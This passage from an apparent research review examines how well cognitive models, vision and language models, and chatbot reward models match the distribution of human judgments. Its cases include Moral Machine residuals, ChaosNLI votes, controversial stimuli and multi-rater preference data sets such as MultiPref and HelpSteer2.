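To find out which was right, Agrawal and colleagues looked at similar dilemmas with equal numbers on both sides, no crossing signal, only those four kinds of human in the car's path and only pets in the other lane. In the 44 others they found with at least 50 answers, the share of respondents who chose to kill the humans ranged from 11.3% to 25.5%. They concluded that the data for the original dilemma were noisy and that the model should not be changed to fit them.

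This cannot be ordinary sampling noise, however. With 649 independent answers, the standard error would be less than 0.02. The standardized residual is about 70, so any item-level test would rank this dilemma among the model's clearest failures.

The number of answers is also suspicious. Under the rules Awad and colleagues describe, this exact dilemma should have come up fewer than ten times in 15 million decisions. The same rules predict about 2,200 answers for a dilemma with one particular human and one particular pet, which is reasonably close to the numbers in the data.

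The dilemma with the second-largest raw residual also has more answers than expected, 924 instead of about 240. An old woman and a pregnant woman were crossing illegally in the car's path, with a dog and a cat in the other lane. Only 5.1% of the answers were to kill the women, compared with 14.7% to 35.8% on 12 similar dilemmas. Hundreds of repeated submissions of the same answer could explain both cases, although Agrawal and colleagues do not identify a cause.

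The other three of the five largest raw residuals were probably real errors, since the network's predictions were close to the observed frequencies. Raw residuals were therefore useful at first, but they became less useful as the model improved, because the real errors shrank and the anomalies remained. The dilemma with 649 answers stayed at the top of the list throughout the study.

### Four rounds of repairs

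In each round, the researchers inspected the largest smoothed residuals, grouped the dilemmas by hand, and added features to describe what the groups had in common.

The first round revealed the errors on humans versus animals and old versus young. These are two of the six contrasts that Moral Machine's designers deliberately varied, so Agrawal and colleagues added all six. The others were male versus female, fat versus fit, high versus low status, and more versus fewer characters. The second round added contrasts the designers had not varied separately, such as pregnant women versus other humans, and divided age into finer categories. The third and fourth rounds combined the contrasts with the crossing signal and the car's position, first two at a time and then three at a time.

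In the table, AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen decision to save the left side above a randomly chosen decision to save the right side. AIC measures misfit and adds a small penalty for each parameter. The researchers divided AIC by the number of answers. With this much data, the result is almost exactly twice the log loss.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | AIC per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
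| Penalties only | 63.0% | 0.631 | 1.303 |
| Utilities only | 71.9% | 0.779 | 1.161 |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 0.814 | 1.052 |
| After round 1 | 76.0% | 0.823 | 1.021 |
| After round 2 | 76.4% | 0.825 | 1.019 |
| After round 3 | 76.4% | 0.829 | 1.003 |
| After round 4 | 76.8% | 0.830 | 0.999 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 | 0.999 |

Adding the six contrasts to the network's inputs helped only on smaller data sets. With enough data, the network had apparently learned them from the characters alone.

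A standard statistical search did much worse. It started with Hybrid's features and their two-way and three-way combinations, 1,562 in all, and repeatedly removed those with no clear effect. It ended with 181 features, an accuracy of 75.8% and an AIC of 1.040 per answer, worse than the repaired model after one round. "Humans versus animals" is hard to find this way because it depends on all the characters on both sides at once.

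Agrawal and colleagues describe the final model as entirely interpretable. It is much simpler than the network, but it has 211 weights, up from 22, and the weights no longer have their original meaning. A man has a utility of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, so a reader who saw only those two numbers would think that people value them almost equally. Most of the preference for humans now comes from the humans-versus-animals feature, which has a weight of 1.034.

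Whether that feature applies to a group of humans depends on who is in the other lane, so the repaired model is no longer a standard reward model. The same is true of the context-dependent network for gambles.

### Three preregistered experiments

The researchers then recruited 2,086 new participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test three of the patterns they had found, and registered their predictions in advance.

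After the first round of repairs, the model favored humans over animals too strongly when all the humans were criminals. In the first experiment, people chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal in 63% to 78% of cases, depending on the signal and the car's position, and the other humans in 79% to 91%. All 18 predicted differences were statistically significant, but they are not 18 independent confirmations because each result for a criminal was used in three comparisons.

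The difference carried over to the new participants better than the frequencies did. In the same dilemmas on Moral Machine, people had saved the criminal only 37% to 56% of the time. A model that matched those frequencies exactly would have been wrong by 15 to 26 percentage points in the experiment.

The second experiment compared a child with an old person, then added an adult to both sides. An additive model has to make the same prediction both times because the adults cancel out. On Moral Machine, however, people were less willing to save a child who was crossing illegally if an adult was there too. In one pair of dilemmas, the rate of saving the child fell from 64% to 52%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking the law but not the adults with them. They predicted a difference in the four comparisons with illegal crossing and none in the other eight. By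 their count, they were right about three of the four and seven of the eight.

The manuscript's detailed results for this experiment list higher rates of saving the child's side when an adult was present, such as 71% against 64%, which is the opposite of the prediction. The column labels may be swapped, since the text describes differences in the predicted direction. If the labels are correct, the three significant differences contradict the hypothesis.

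The third experiment dealt with dilemmas that have no crossing signal. When the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, people treated the missing signal as halfway between legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading for a man or a large person, they saved that person only 14% to 19% of the time, below the halfway point of 25% to 27%. All eight predictions held, including the four that there would be no difference.

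The researchers counted 36 of the 38 predictions as successful. The 11 successful predictions of no difference are weaker evidence than the others, because a test can miss a small effect. But the researchers chose samples large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting effects of the size they had estimated from Moral Machine.

### When the reference model is wrong

Smoothed residuals can only show errors that the reference model does not share. Hybrid and the network both received a description of the dilemma but no information about the person answering. If people in different countries answer differently, neither model can predict this, so comparing their predictions will not reveal it.

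The condition for using smoothed residuals is a useful guide only if the two models' errors are largely unrelated. Suppose both models predict 0.7 on every item in a group where the true frequency is 0.5. The smoothed residuals are zero, so they contain no information about the error. Yet the left side of the inequality is −0.04, which is below any possible sampling variance, so the condition appears to hold.

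Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, validated their reference model more carefully. They studied 10.9 million games of 4-in-a-row, a more complex relative of tic-tac-toe. They trained 25 networks of increasing size until the score stopped improving, then checked that the best network reproduced patterns in human play, such as how often people block a threat. Its log loss per move was 0.300 lower than that of an extensively tested cognitive model. Comparing the two suggested three additions to the cognitive model. One, concerning defensive play, lowered its log loss by 0.031, only about a tenth of the gap.

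The reference model's probabilities can also be wrong. Neural networks are often miscalibrated, so Agrawal and colleagues plotted the observed frequencies against the network's predictions. The fitted line had a slope of 1.003 and an intercept of 0.001, close to the 1 and 0 of perfect calibration, but this check doesn't detect errors that cancel out.

One of the dilemmas about age is a clear example. Of the 5,758 answers, 52% chose to kill the left side, while Hybrid predicted 64% and the network 40%. Hybrid was too high by 11 percentage points, but the smoothed residual makes the error look twice as large. With so many answers, the observed frequency is the better guide unless the data are faulty.

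Judging residuals against a reference model can also miss a real exception. In the second round, 29% of 1,113 people chose to kill the left side in one dilemma, while the repaired model predicted 79% and the network 68%. The smoothed residual is only 11 points, so a researcher relying on it would give this dilemma low priority. The answers may be faulty, like those in the dilemma with 649 answers, or people may have treated this dilemma differently for a reason the network had not learned. Answers to similar dilemmas can't always show which explanation is right. In Birnbaum's experiments with gambles, most people reversed their choice when the same payoffs and probabilities appeared in a different format.

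The best solution is to ask new people. If the true frequency in the dilemma with 649 answers is about 17%, as the network predicted, ten new answers would almost certainly show that 99.4% is wrong. Items whose raw and smoothed residuals disagree are therefore good ones to repeat.

### Automating the search

Scientific regret minimization originally required a very large data set to train the reference model. It also required a person to find patterns in the residuals. Researchers have since tried to remove both requirements.

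In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Centaur, on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. They then used it as a ready-made reference for an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. Participants saw ratings of two products by four experts of differing reliability and judged which product was better.

The language model DeepSeek-R1 hypothesized that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. This rule had an AIC of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better). The researchers inspected the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert approved of it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two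 strategies lowered the AIC to 71.7.

*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) automates the revision with another language model, Qwen3-32B. A program fits a simple model to each participant and lists the choices on which the model's log loss is at least 0.05 higher than Centaur's. Qwen3-32B then uses the list to rewrite the model's code. The researchers repeated this five times per run, with ten runs from each of three starting theories. The final models had an average AIC of 80.7, and the best reached 71.73, slightly better than Centaur. Several of the final models gave extra weight to the most reliable expert.

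Selecting choices where Centaur has the lower log loss can make the simple model's predictions look too moderate even when they are correct. Suppose the simple model correctly predicts a probability of 0.7 for one option and Centaur predicts 0.8. Centaur has the lower log loss only when the participant chooses that option, so only those choices go on the list. Qwen3-32B would then receive only cases that seem to call for a more extreme prediction. Selecting choices by the difference between the two predicted probabilities would avoid this bias.

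The result also needs to be tested on other data. If the same choices are used to revise, fit and rank the models, the best of 30 runs will look better than it is. AIC does not correct for this, because it penalizes extra parameters but not a long search. Binz and colleagues say the models predict behavior at the noise ceiling, but they estimated that ceiling from Centaur, not from repeated answers. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) concludes that such estimates are trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

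A later system, AutoCog, collects new human answers instead of using a reference model. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, had language models design experiments for which two theories made different predictions, run them online, and revise the theory that did worse. After ten experiments with 25 people each, the best theory was similar to the one Binz and colleagues had found with Centaur. It also predicted the choices in the older study of product ratings better than the standard theories did.

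In a second series, the experts gave ratings on a scale instead of just approving or disapproving. Under the winning theory, an extra point matters less when the ratings are already high. The researchers tested this in a preregistered study with new participants. When one product was a point ahead at the low end of the scale and the other was a point ahead at the high end, people chose the first 58% of the time, which was clearly above chance. In a second test, the researchers raised all the ratings by the same amount, which should have weakened people's preferences. The share choosing the predicted product fell only from 77.4% to 74.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop included zero.

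## Tests with many judgments per image or sentence

When every item has hundreds of answers, the observed frequencies are precise enough to compare directly with the model's predictions, without a second model to smooth out the noise. The largest data sets of this kind come from research on vision and language, where people name the object in an image or judge how two sentences are related.

The models in these studies predict labels instead of preferences, but many of them calculate probabilities the way a reward model does. An image classifier gives each possible label a score. If there are only two labels, the probability of each is a logistic function of the difference between their scores.

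### Agreement by object and by image

*Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) compared people, monkeys and neural networks on 2,400 images. Each image showed one of 24 objects, such as a zebra, at a random angle, size and position against an unrelated background. Participants saw each image for a tenth of a second, then chose between the correct object and one other. There were 276 of these two-way tasks, one for each pair of objects.

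The researchers collected 927,296 answers from 1,472 people online and 836,117 from five macaques. They concentrated on 240 of the images and collected about 1,424 human answers for each, so the standard error of an image's recognition rate is at most 0.013.

The networks, released between 2012 and 2016, were among the best image classifiers of their time. The researchers correlated each network's pattern of performance with the human pattern, then divided by a measure of how reproducible the two patterns were. A model identical to the pooled human participants would score 1 on average, however noisy the answers. Five other people, who each answered about 53,000 times, provided a more realistic ceiling.

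| Level of comparison | Five other people | Monkeys | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of objects, averaged over images | 0.94 | 0.77 | above 0.8 |
| Single images | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Single images with a particular wrong option | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Inception-v3 agreed with people more closely than any other network tested. For the two image-level comparisons, the researchers first subtracted the average for each object or pair, so that differences in difficulty between objects could not raise a network's score. Squaring the correlations shows that Inception-v3 explained about 38% of the reproducible differences between images of the same object, while the five other people explained 92%. The networks were much better at predicting which objects people confuse than which images cause the confusion.

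The researchers then tested whether the object's size, distance from the center, angle or contrast with the background could explain the residuals. Together, the four explained only about 10% of the reproducible variance. The network already responded to these features much as people do, for instance by performing better on large, central objects.

The residuals were systematic, however, even though none of the obvious features explained them. Copies of Inception-v3 trained from different random starting points shared 79% of the reproducible variance in their residuals, and networks with other architectures shared 70% with Inception-v3. When the researchers kept the architecture but changed the training images, the figure fell to 57%.

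Any noise in $f$ for an item enters every model's residual for that item, which makes the models' errors look more alike when their residuals are compared. Rajalingham and colleagues avoided this by calculating the two sets of residuals from separate halves of the answers.

### Do newer vision models agree better with people?

Rajalingham and colleagues expected future networks of the same type to fail at the image level too, although they acknowledged that larger ones might succeed. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks and tested them on the same 240 images. Agreement with the behavioral data kept rising with the amount of computing used in training. If $S$ is the agreement score, with a maximum of 1, and $C$ is the number of training operations, their fitted curve is

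$$1-S=1.4\left(\frac{C}{10^{13}}\right)^{-0.06}$$

The curve approaches perfect agreement, but very slowly. Halving the remaining disagreement would take roughly 100,000 times as much computing.

Other studies have been less encouraging. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) cites work in which agreement on individual images stayed low even as larger models became better at recognizing distorted ones. Those studies used Cohen's kappa, which measures whether two observers fail on the same images:

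$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies.

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) applied this measure to 45 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models had to identify the objects in 80 black silhouettes, for which ten people's answers already existed. Although 34 models were more accurate than the average person, only four matched the average kappa between two people (0.49). Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score. The median kappa for the other 30 of the 34 was 78% of the human average.

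Part of this gap could reflect the models' accuracy. Athreya and Malladi argue that kappa and accuracy can vary independently, but a model that makes few errors can share few of people's errors. People recognized 72% of the silhouettes on average. If a model recognized 95% and failed only on silhouettes that nobody recognized, its kappa would be only 0.24. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) makes the same point about a popular benchmark, on which a model needs roughly human accuracy to reach the highest possible agreement. A model can therefore have a low kappa because it recognizes images that people miss, even if the images it misses are also hard for people.

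Results also depend on the difficulty of the images. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped image distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of an image, made more human-like errors than vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. Under stronger distortion the order reversed, which a single average over all the distortions would have hidden. None of the models, most of them older, agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

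### Sentence pairs with 100 votes each

People usually agree about what is in a clear photograph, but they often disagree about what a sentence implies. Suppose one sentence is "A man is playing guitar on a stage" and another is "A man is performing for an audience." Some people will say the second follows from the first, and others will say it might or might not be true. Fewer people would choose the third possible answer, that the two contradict each other.

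The ChaosNLI data set contains 100 votes on each of 4,645 items. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that the data set's creators chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed or a model's predictions had differed from the majority. They then collected new votes, so the selection does not bias the vote frequencies. But the items are more ambiguous than usual, and a model's errors on them may not be typical of its errors elsewhere.

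Baan and colleagues used 1,514 of these items to test RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. For each item, they measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the shares of the 100 votes by adding up the absolute differences and halving the total. If a model predicts 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three answers and the votes split 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.3.

The rescaling described earlier was temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence that divides all of a model's scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. In a reward model, this would shrink every reward difference by the same factor. The scaled model looked well calibrated, but its average distance from the human votes was still 0.22. Scaling reduced the number of items with very large errors, but also the number with almost no error. It can't change which answer gets the highest probability,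 so RoBERTa's top answer still differed from the majority's on 26% of the items.

A model that predicts the exact vote shares scores worse on this calibration measure because it always favors the majority answer but with an average probability of only about 0.75, which the measure counts as underconfidence.

Scoring the probabilities against individual votes would fix this problem, but errors that cancel among items with similar predictions would remain hidden.

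### Human votes as a yardstick

An average distance of 0.22 is hard to interpret without knowing what a good model could achieve. For comparison, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of each item's 100 votes at random and used the sample's vote shares as predicted probabilities. On an item where the full vote is 70 to 30, these predictions would be off by about 0.07 on average.

Two of these classifiers had almost identical distributions of errors across items. To make one match the other, about 2% of the items would have to move to a different error range. For RoBERTa to match the human reference, 50% would have to move, and temperature scaling lowered this only to 45%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two human samples was 0.004, while RoBERTa's divergence from the human reference was 0.688 before scaling and 0.611 after.

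The reference is slightly too favorable to people because the 20 votes are among the 100 used to test them. Votes from 20 new people would typically be about 22% further from the observed shares. This difference is much too small to explain RoBERTa's errors.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, calculated how many human votes would be as accurate as a panel of models. Their 32 models, mostly from 2025 and 2026, included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model answered 1,000 items from each of ChaosNLI's three parts, giving one answer per item, and the panel's prediction was the share of models that gave each answer.

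If $h_l$ is the share of people who chose answer $l$, the expected squared error of $m$ randomly drawn human votes is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(1-\sum_l h_l^2\right)$$

On the part that Baan and colleagues used, one human vote has an average squared error of 0.34, and four votes together have 0.085. The panel's error was 0.091, so its 32 answers together were as accurate as about 3.75 human votes. On the other two parts, they were as accurate as 2.30 and 3.45 votes. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise these figures only to about 4.0, 2.4 and 3.7, because the models tend to make the same errors.

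Differences in how often people and models gave each answer overall accounted for between 0.1% and 11% of the panel's squared error. The rest came from differences that varied from item to item, which a comparison of overall frequencies would have missed.

These results do not show how accurate each model's own probabilities are. Li and colleagues used settings that make a model give its most probable answer, so a model that assigned nearly equal probabilities to two answers would still vote for only one. The panel's prediction reflects disagreement between models, and a single model's probabilities might match people's votes better than the panel's prediction does.

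Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that a panel of nine models was further from the human votes on more disputed items. The average distance was 0.19 on the third of items with the least disagreement and 0.35 on the third with the most. Some increase is unavoidable with nine votes, because nine randomly chosen people would be off by about 0.14 on an evenly split two-way question and by nothing on a unanimous one. But the panel's average distance was above 0.14 even on the least disputed third, so the small number of votes can't account for all of the distance.

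### Controversial stimuli

Two models can score similarly because they make the same predictions on most test items. Collecting more judgments on those items will do little to show which model is better. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, instead created images on which two models confidently disagreed.

Their algorithm starts with random noise and changes the image step by step until, for example, model A sees a 7 and model B sees a 3. It measures the disagreement with

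$$\min\{q_A(7),\;1-q_A(3),\;q_B(3),\;1-q_B(7)\}$$

where $q_A(7)$ is the probability model A gives to the image containing a 7. The score is high only if each model is confident that its own digit is present and the other's is absent. The researchers accepted images with a score of at least 0.75. At least one of the models must be badly wrong about each of them, whatever people answer.

Each answer is much more informative when the models' predictions differ widely. Suppose one model predicts that 90% of people will see a 7, another predicts 10%, and one of them is right. The majority of five answers will identify the right model 99% of the time. But if a model predicts 70% and the true frequency is 75%, detecting the error takes about 660 answers.

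Golan and colleagues tested nine models of handwritten digits on 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. Most of the models were classifiers trained only to tell the digits apart. Images on which two such models disagreed often looked meaningless to people, which was evidence against both models. The model that best predicted people's ratings had instead learned what each digit looks like, and it classified an image by inferring which digit could have produced it.

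On the ordinary digits, however, the standard classifiers predicted people's ratings better. In a second experiment, with seven models and small photographs of objects, different models also did best on ordinary and controversial images. Model rankings can therefore differ between ordinary and unusual images. No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment.

The method has since helped distinguish between models of how people judge face similarity. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* compared six networks with the same architecture but different training. On randomly chosen pairs of computer-generated faces, all seen from the front, no network was significantly better than another. On controversial pairs, four networks clearly outperformed the other two, and the gap between the best networks and the noise ceiling widened.

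Here the controversial pairs mostly kept the models in the same order but made the differences between them larger. Changing the type of face changed the order more. A network trained to work out the shape, pose and lighting of a face was among the best on the computer-generated faces, but one trained to identify people in photographs did best on realistic ones.

Controversial items are those on which two models disagree. For reward models, they could be pairs of chatbot answers. These items do not show how common an error is, because the researcher has chosen unusual cases. Searching for such items also misses errors that the models share. In the study by Rajalingham and colleagues, networks with different architectures had largely the same residuals, so a search for disagreements between them would have missed many of the images on which they all differed from people.

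### The cost in answers

The more answers an item has, the smaller the error a researcher can detect on it. The table uses the same standard as before, an 80% chance of detecting the error with a 5% false alarm rate. It assumes independent answers and a prediction near 0.5.

| Data | Items | Answers per item | Total answers | Smallest detectable error on one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main images, Rajalingham and colleagues | 240 | 1,424 | 342,000 | 0.04 |
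| Their other images | 2,160 | 271 | 585,000 | 0.09 |
| ChaosNLI | 4,645 | 100 | 464,500 | 0.14 |
| Silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi | 80 | 10 | 800 | 0.4 |

With ten answers per silhouette, a researcher can compare models over the whole set, but can establish that a model is wrong about a particular silhouette only if the error is very large. With 1,424 answers per image, a researcher can detect smaller errors on individual images. Separating those answers by which wrong option was offered leaves only about 62 for each pairing of image and wrong option, which raises the smallest detectable error to 0.18.

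Detecting an error of 0.10 on every ChaosNLI item requires 196 votes per item, or about 446,000 more votes in total. A study could need far fewer by using the existing votes to find the items where a model seems most wrong and collecting new votes only for those. For 100 items, 196 new votes each comes to 19,600. The final test should use only the new votes, because the existing ones were used to select the items.

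## Language-model reward models checked against several raters per comparison

Data sets for training chatbots have far fewer votes per item than ChaosNLI, often three to five for each pair of answers. With so few votes, raters will split on many pairs by chance, so a confident prediction on a split pair is not enough to show that a reward model is overconfident.

### What majority labels do to predicted probabilities

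Developers usually build this kind of reward model by replacing the last layer of an existing language model with one that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. They then train the model to minimize log loss on pairs of answers under the logistic rule.

Log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of training labels that favor an answer. If every vote counts as a label, that share is $p$ on average. But developers often reduce the votes on a pair to one majority label, and a majority picks the more popular answer more often than a single rater does.

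| True frequency $p$ | Share of majority labels, three raters | Share of majority labels, five raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If each rater prefers one answer with probability $p=0.8$, a model that perfectly fits the majority vote of five raters has a reward difference of 2.8, twice the 1.4 that would match individual raters. Its accuracy is unaffected because it still ranks the answers correctly.

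Recalibration can undo some of this. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a model rated the severity of cyberbullying in comments that had five labels each. When trained on majority labels, the model had a squared-error distance of 0.294 from the raters' label shares. A simple recalibration lowered this to 0.182 and a more flexible one to 0.164, while training on the label shares gave 0.155. The recalibrations used only majority labels, so they corrected general overconfidence without information about which comments divided the raters.

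*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that such corrections can bring a model's probabilities close to the vote shares overall but can't recover which items people disagree about most. Learning that from votes takes many raters per item, whereas matching the shares overall takes only a few.

Other researchers propose dropping majority labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the vote shares, because persistent disagreement often reflects real ambiguity. For testing, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) measures calibration against the label of a randomly drawn rater, so a model that matches the vote shares scores well.

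Some developers drop the pairs on which raters disagreed. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied how this choice affects a reward model for summaries. They trained the same model on four sets of 2,000 pairs, selected for high agreement, for low agreement, for a balanced range of agreement, or at random. The balanced set gave the highest accuracy on 1,267 test pairs, and the low-agreement set gave clearly the lowest.

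The choice of pairs also changed what the model rewarded. With high-agreement pairs, its rewards had a rank correlation of 0.75 with experts' ratings of factual consistency and 0.51 with their ratings of relevance. With balanced pairs, the correlations were 0.35 for consistency and 0.74 for relevance. Neither accuracy nor rank correlation shows whether the predicted probabilities were right.

### How often raters diverge, and why

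*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual votes in two data sets of chatbot answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, who judged one answer slightly or significantly better or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, who scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The paper counts a one-point difference between these scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

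The researchers called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers restored the high-disagreement pairs that the original release of HelpSteer2 had left out.

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each data set and drew up ten categories. Three researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each set. A pair could have several causes.

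| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Claims that the chatbot can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
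| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in taste and perspective, not from careless rating. Their categories make that plausible, but they classified only pairs on which raters diverged. Raters may also often agree on pairs that differ in length. To show that length causes disagreement, a researcher would have to compare how often raters diverge on pairs with and without a large length difference.

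### Predicted strength of preference

The researchers trained two kinds of reward model, both based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One used the logistic rule, and the other used regression to predict each answer's helpfulness score. They trained each kind once on combined labels and once on every rater's judgment, then tested the models on 500 new pairs per data set.

The researchers also tested two larger public models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, but only on MultiPref, because both had been trained on parts of HelpSteer2.

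The table gives each model's average preference strength on two groups of pairs: clear preferences, where no rater rejected the answer the majority chose, and ties, where most raters called the answers equally good. For models that use the logistic rule, strength is the probability the model gives the answer it prefers. For the others, it is the difference between the two rewards.

| Reward model | Data | Clear preference | Tie |
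|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, majority labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Logistic, all votes | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Skywork | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Logistic, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Logistic, all votes | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Nemotron (difference) | MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 |
| Regression, combined labels (difference) | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Regression, all votes (difference) | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

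Training on all votes weakened every model's preferences, both where raters clearly preferred one response and where they tied. The regression model's differences fell by more than half in both cases. The effect is much like that of recalibration.

On diverging pairs, the regression model trained on combined labels predicted an average difference of 1.22, which is 22% smaller than on clear preferences but above the 0.86 on ties. In a stricter group, where each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it, the average was 1.34. Zhang and colleagues concluded that reward models favor one answer about as strongly on diverging pairs as on clear preferences, even after training on all votes.

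The probabilities for ties also need careful interpretation, because the measure can't go below 0.5. If people were evenly split on every pair, a model whose probabilities were off by 0.1 in random directions would have an average strength of 0.6.

### When a confident prediction on a split pair is correct

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A on every pair, and a reward model correctly predicts 0.8 for each pair. The probability that four raters agree is $0.8^4+0.2^4=0.41$, so they will split on about 59% of the pairs. The model will be equally confident on split and unanimous pairs, and its prediction will be correct for both. Whenever pairs are grouped by observed votes, which ones count as divisive depends partly on chance.

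Even if $p$ were 0.88 on every pair, 40% of them would have a split vote. That is close to MultiPref's 39%, but the comparison is rough because MultiPref allows ties and Zhang and colleagues left out splits with only slight preferences.

The conclusion changes if $p$ varies between pairs. Suppose it is 0.95 on half of them and 0.65 on the other half. Four raters will split on 19% of the first half and 81% of the second, so most split pairs come from the second. A correct model's average prediction is 0.71 on split pairs and 0.89 on unanimous ones. A model that predicted the same probability for both groups would be wrong about many pairs.

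The stricter definition of divergence removes pairs on which raters had only weak preferences, but it still depends on which votes the raters happen to cast. Suppose again that $p$ is 0.8 on every pair, and that half the votes for each answer are significant preferences. Four raters would then include a significant vote for each answer on 28% of pairs. If significant votes for the less popular answer made up only 4% of all votes instead of 10%, the figure would be 12%, close to the 11% of MultiPref pairs that meet the stricter definition. A few careless ratings could also make some pairs meet it. Meeting the stricter definition therefore makes it more likely that people hold strong opposing views on a pair, but doesn't prove that they do.

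More votes on the same pair would establish its true frequency. Gooding and Mansoor give an example of two summaries that each received 11 of 22 votes. If $p$ were 0.8, the more popular summary would get 11 votes or fewer about once in 600 times, whereas four raters would split 2–2 about 15% of the time. Distinguishing a true frequency of 0.5 from a prediction of 0.8 with the usual 80% power takes about 20 new votes per pair. Whether individual raters would give the same answer again is a separate question.

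A test that needs no new votes would use two of the four existing votes on each MultiPref pair to select pairs on which raters disagree, and the other two to check the predictions.

A researcher can also group pairs by their features. For example, they could take every pair in which one answer refuses the request and the other complies, including pairs the raters agreed on, and compare the average prediction with the average vote. With 200 such pairs and four votes on each, a prediction of 0.8 and a true frequency of 0.7 would give an expected $Z$ of about −7 if the votes were independent. The causes that Zhang and colleagues identified are good candidates for such groups, provided that someone classifies all the pairs without looking at the votes.

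Zhang and colleagues examined some of these features for a language model acting as a judge. When one answer complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time, the refusal 18%, and otherwise called a tie. Refusals that stated a complete inability to help lost 71% of their comparisons with other refusals. All of these comparisons used diverging pairs. There are no matching percentages for the human raters, so the results don't show how far the judge's preferences differ from people's.

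### Rewards as distributions

A standard reward model can't distinguish indifference from strong opposing preferences. If everyone finds two answers equally good, or if half of people strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other, the right prediction is 0.5 and the right reward difference is 0.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that give each answer a distribution of rewards. In their main version, the reward of answer A follows a normal curve with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$. The difference between two rewards has a mean of $\mu_A-\mu_B$ and a variance of

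$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards, which the researchers set higher in training when more raters called a tie. A difference within 0.5 of zero means a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 a slight preference, and a larger one a significant preference.

Suppose both means are equal and $\rho=0$. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of raters will call a tie. If both are 1, it predicts that 28% will call a tie and about 14% will significantly prefer each answer. The researchers trained the model to match the shares of these votes.

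A second version, for HelpSteer2, predicted the probability of each helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It treated an answer as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 were likely.

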